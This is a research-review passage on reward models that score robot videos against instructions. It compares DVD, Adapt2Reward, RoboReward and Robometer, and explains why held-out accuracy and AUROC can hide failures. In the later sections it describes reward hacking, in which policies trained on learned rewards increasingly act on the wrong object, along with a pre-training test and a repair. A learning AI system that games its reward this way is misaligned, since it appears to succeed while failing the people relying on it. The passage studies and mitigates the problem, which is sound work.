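Yang and colleagues trained Adapt2Reward on 280 successful and 280 failed robot videos per task. Some of the failures came from random movement and others from policies that nearly succeeded. The model scores a video against a written instruction instead of a demonstration. When Yang and colleagues used the failures in the simplest way, training the model to output 1 for success and 0 for failure, it gave high rewards to failed attempts at a task it hadn't trained on.

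They therefore sorted each task's failures into three clusters. In the drawer task, the arm wanders over the table in one cluster, closes the drawer and reopens it in another, and lines up with the drawer but doesn't finish in the third. Each cluster has its own "failure prompt", a short learned code that the model takes as input along with the task's description. Training matches each failed video to the description combined with its cluster's failure prompt, and each successful video to the description alone.

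Yang and colleagues then compared the two rewards in DVD's simulator on four tasks for which neither had robot videos. Random actions succeeded in 15.3% of trials.

| Training videos | DVD | Adapt2Reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot videos only | 19.0% | 29.9% | 10.9 points |
| Robot videos and 3 human tasks | 28.3% | 44.7% | 16.4 points |
| Robot videos and 6 human tasks | 31.9% | 69.3% | 37.4 points |
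| Robot videos and 9 human tasks | 40.1% | 67.0% | 26.9 points |

Adapt2Reward did better than DVD in every row, but the failed videos probably don't account for the whole difference. It had the same failed robot videos in all four rows, yet its lead was more than three times as large with six human tasks as with none. It also starts from a model pretrained on 17 million examples of images or video with text, adjusts its video encoder during training, and learns from captions that name the object, such as "opening drawer". The encoder alone doesn't explain the lead, because DVD did worse when Yang and colleagues gave it theirs. Adapt2Reward did worse without the failed videos, so they do help, but the comparison with DVD doesn't show by how much.

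The remedy also requires someone to collect and label failures, which Yang and colleagues did using the simulator's true reward. They did not test the method on a real robot.

### Robot videos, planning and the best match

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested how much DVD depends on robot videos and on its planner. They trained DVD's comparison network with three sets of robot videos. They then used each network's scores both with DVD's planner and with their own learned policy, which looks up similar robot recordings and reproduces them. The table shows average success over the four simulated scenes, where random behaviour succeeded in 22.8% of trials.

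| Robot videos used to train the score | DVD's planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of the target tasks | 55.2% | 73.3% |
| Videos of other tasks | 44.9% | 56.8% |
| None | 36.8% | 61.0% |

Without robot videos, DVD's planner did only moderately better than chance. But the learned policy reached 61.0% with the same kind of score, so much of the shortfall came from planning. The policy did about as well without robot videos as with videos of other tasks, given that results varied by 10 points or more between training runs.

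Chane-Sane and colleagues think the policy's comparison is easier because it matches the demonstration to real recordings of complete movements, while DVD's planner matches it to short, artificial videos of part of a movement. Yang and colleagues raise a similar objection to DVD's planner, and in their tests they replaced its three 20-frame plans with a single 60-frame plan. The policy may also have benefited from its recordings, which show the arm moving through three random points in the scene and could include more useful movements than DVD's random action sequences.

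The lookup also gave a hint of reward hacking. Choosing the recording with the highest similarity score to the demonstration worked less well than averaging the top 1% of recordings. Chane-Sane and colleagues suspect that the best match sometimes scores highly without showing the task. They don't show that this happened, though, and averaging could also help by smoothing out differences between recordings.

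Their own similarity measure, which needs no robot videos, did better than DVD's in the tabletop scenes, at 71.3%. They then tried it in a simulated kitchen where the robot could open a microwave, a hinged door and a sliding door. The policy opened the sliding door in over 99% of trials when the researchers picked the right recording for it, but in 41.7% when the similarity measure picked the recordings.

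The robot did worse at opening the microwave. From one of the two camera positions, it succeeded in 6.6% of trials, compared with 8.5% when it chose recordings at random and 27.2% with the right recording. It often opened the wrong object, which Chane-Sane and colleagues attribute to the Something-Something labels, because they put every kind of opening in one class.

### When held-out accuracy misleads

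Testing a reward on a robot is slow, so researchers often test it first on labelled videos held out of training. For DVD, this test was misleading. The version trained only on robot videos had the highest validation accuracy, at 99%, compared with 89% for the version also trained on human videos of 12 tasks. But the robot-only version did worse in new scenes and on new tasks.

The robot-only version's 99% mostly reflects an easy test. Chen and colleagues built each version's validation set from the tasks in its training data, so the two versions were tested on different videos. The robot-only set had 48 robot videos of three tasks, filmed in the same two layouts as the training videos. The other set also included videos of people doing 12 tasks in many places.

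Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, including Finn, found in *RoboReward* (January 2026) that a reward model's held-out accuracy can be a good guide to the success of policies trained with it. They saved one reward model at several stages of training, measured each version's error on held-out simulated episodes, and used each version to train robot policies on three tasks. More accurate versions led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

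These findings are compatible because the tests differed. Lee and colleagues gave every version the same test, using episodes from the simulated tasks that the robot would go on to learn. In Chen and colleagues' work, the test changed with each version and left out the new scenes and tasks. Held-out accuracy is useful if the test resembles what the robot will do. Even then, a correlation of 0.83 leaves about 31% of the variation in policy performance unexplained. An average can also hide a type of mistake that is rare in the test but becomes common once a robot trains on the reward.

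### The reward models of 2026

RoboReward is a vision-language reward model, a large model trained on images and text that scores a robot video against a written instruction. Its score runs from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Lee and colleagues faced the same shortage of failures as Yang and colleagues, because most of their robot videos were successful demonstrations. They made failures out of these videos in two ways:

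- They kept the video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and a failure if it is to clean the pot.
- They kept the instruction and cut the video short, so that the robot stops partway through the task.

A changed instruction can differ from the original only in the object. DVD's labels can't provide such an example because they don't name objects. The artificial failures improved accuracy a lot. On the five-point scale, the smaller of the two RoboReward models had an average error of 0.85 with both changed instructions and shortened videos, 1.08 without the shortened videos, and 1.45 without either.

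Lee and colleagues also tested 22 models on 2,831 robot episodes with human-checked labels. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest average error, 0.67, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 mini at 0.69. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, scored 0.91. Every model's accuracy varied a lot between robots and scenes. On a real robot arm, training with RoboReward raised success at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%, compared with 90% when a person gave the rewards. Success at moving a toy monkey onto a towel rose from 5% to 50%, compared with 75% when a person gave the rewards. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

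Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, kept human video as the main source of the reward but changed what the reward compares. They warn that a reward learned only from successful videos may favour attempts that look like the demonstrations without having the same effect. Their model therefore learns from videos of people how points on the relevant objects tend to move from one frame to the next. For each point, the robot's reward depends on the angle between the predicted movement $\Delta p^{\text{pred}}$ and the observed movement $\Delta p^{\text{track}}$:

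$$r_t = \sum \max\left(\frac{\Delta p^{\text{pred}}_t \cdot \Delta p^{\text{track}}_t}{\|\Delta p^{\text{pred}}_t\|\,\|\Delta p^{\text{track}}_t\|},\; 0\right)$$

The reward for a point is 1 if it moves in exactly the predicted direction, and 0 if it moves at a right angle or backwards. An arm that makes the right gesture beside the microwave gets little reward, because the microwave's door doesn't move. With ten robot demonstrations to start from, about an hour of practice on a real robot raised success by more than 30%. This reward still relies on a separate step to find the relevant object in the image. If that step picks out the wrong drawer, the robot will presumably be rewarded for moving it.

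Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, combined several of these ideas on a much larger scale. Their training data contains over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, as well as videos of people. Like DVD, Robometer learns from pairs of videos, but it learns to judge which of the two better fulfils a written instruction. The pairs are of three kinds:

- a success and a failure, or a better and a worse attempt, at the same task;
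- videos of two different tasks, where the one that doesn't match the instruction gets a progress score of zero;
- a successful video and a version of it that runs partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The different-task pairs resemble DVD's own training method, and the other two kinds supply the failures that DVD lacked. Robometer also estimates, frame by frame, how far the task has progressed and whether it is complete. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested how well different versions ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts in new scenes, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking and 0 meaning no better than chance. A version that learned only to estimate progress scored 0.31. Adding the comparisons raised this to 0.54, and adding real failures raised it to 0.64.

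They also found that when a robot learned by trial and error, RoboReward often gave the highest score for the wrong task, such as picking up the wrong object, and so reinforced the mistake. After the same amount of practice on a real robot, success rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward and to 85% with Robometer.

### More successes and more wrong drawers

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) showed that Robometer has a similar weakness, and that the usual checks can miss it. The paper studied wrong-object failures, in which the robot does the instructed action to the wrong object. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. A wrong-object failure was counted when it didn't do this but opened the upper drawer by more than 20 mm.

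Before training with a learned reward, the policy opened the right drawer in 17.2% of trials and failed by acting on the wrong object in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained it further with different rewards and tested every trained policy from the same 512 starting points.

| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
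| RoboReward (larger model) | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| The simulator's own measure of completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Someone who trained with Robometer and looked only at the success rate would conclude that the reward worked, because the robot gets better at the real task while also hacking the reward.

The other usual check is whether the reward separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Robometer's AUROC on the untrained policy's attempts was 0.850, but it was only 0.539 when successes were compared with wrong-object failures alone.

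This is hard to see in the overall figure because wrong-object failures are a minority. Of the 424 failures, 72 (17%) involved the wrong drawer. Robometer's AUROC was 0.539 for these and 0.914 for the other 352, in most of which the robot made little progress. The overall AUROC is the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850. If Robometer had ranked successes against wrong-object failures at random, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.84.

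Luo and colleagues explain the rise in both outcomes with a standard result about training that penalizes a policy for departing from its initial behaviour. Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the initial probability of a behaviour $\tau$, $r(\tau)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The best policy then has

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}.$$

With a strong penalty, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for everything the initial policy does, even if it is below the average for successes. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall. Both outcomes scored about 0.3 above the overall average, so both should grow at a similar rate. In the experiment, successes became 1.6 times as common and wrong-object failures 1.8 times as common.

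Robometer seems to recognize the action but not which drawer the instruction names. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

The problem also appeared when Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials for each reward. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure. The success rate rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measure.

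The explanation also gives researchers a test to run before training. They let the initial policy make 120 to 512 attempts, label the outcomes, and check whether wrong-object failures score above the attempts they could replace. For the drawer, those are all the other attempts. One training run, by comparison, takes 5,040 attempts. The test was correct in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. In one of these, a block-stacking task, wrong-object failures rose from 20% to 69%.

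Their repair changes the images that Robometer scores. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and renders the images again. Opening the upper drawer then earns no reward, because the drawer looks untouched. Training with this reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points. On the real arm, policies trained this way had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials. A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any other object moves, didn't work for the drawer because successful attempts also nudge the neighbouring drawers. The repair needs a simulator that can reset individual objects, so it can't correct rewards for a robot that learns entirely in the real world.

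Luo and colleagues mention DVD only as an earlier reward learned from human videos and did not test it, so the claim that DVD would share the problem is an inference. It rests on DVD's labels, which don't name specific objects, and on the kitchen results of Chane-Sane and colleagues, who trained on the same labels. Chen and colleagues counted only successes, so their experiments couldn't have revealed the problem. In one real-robot test, the arm had to push a tissue box to the left, with a stuffed animal also in the set-up. Pushing the stuffed animal to the left would have fitted the label "pushing something from right to left" equally well, but it would have appeared in the results as an ordinary failure.
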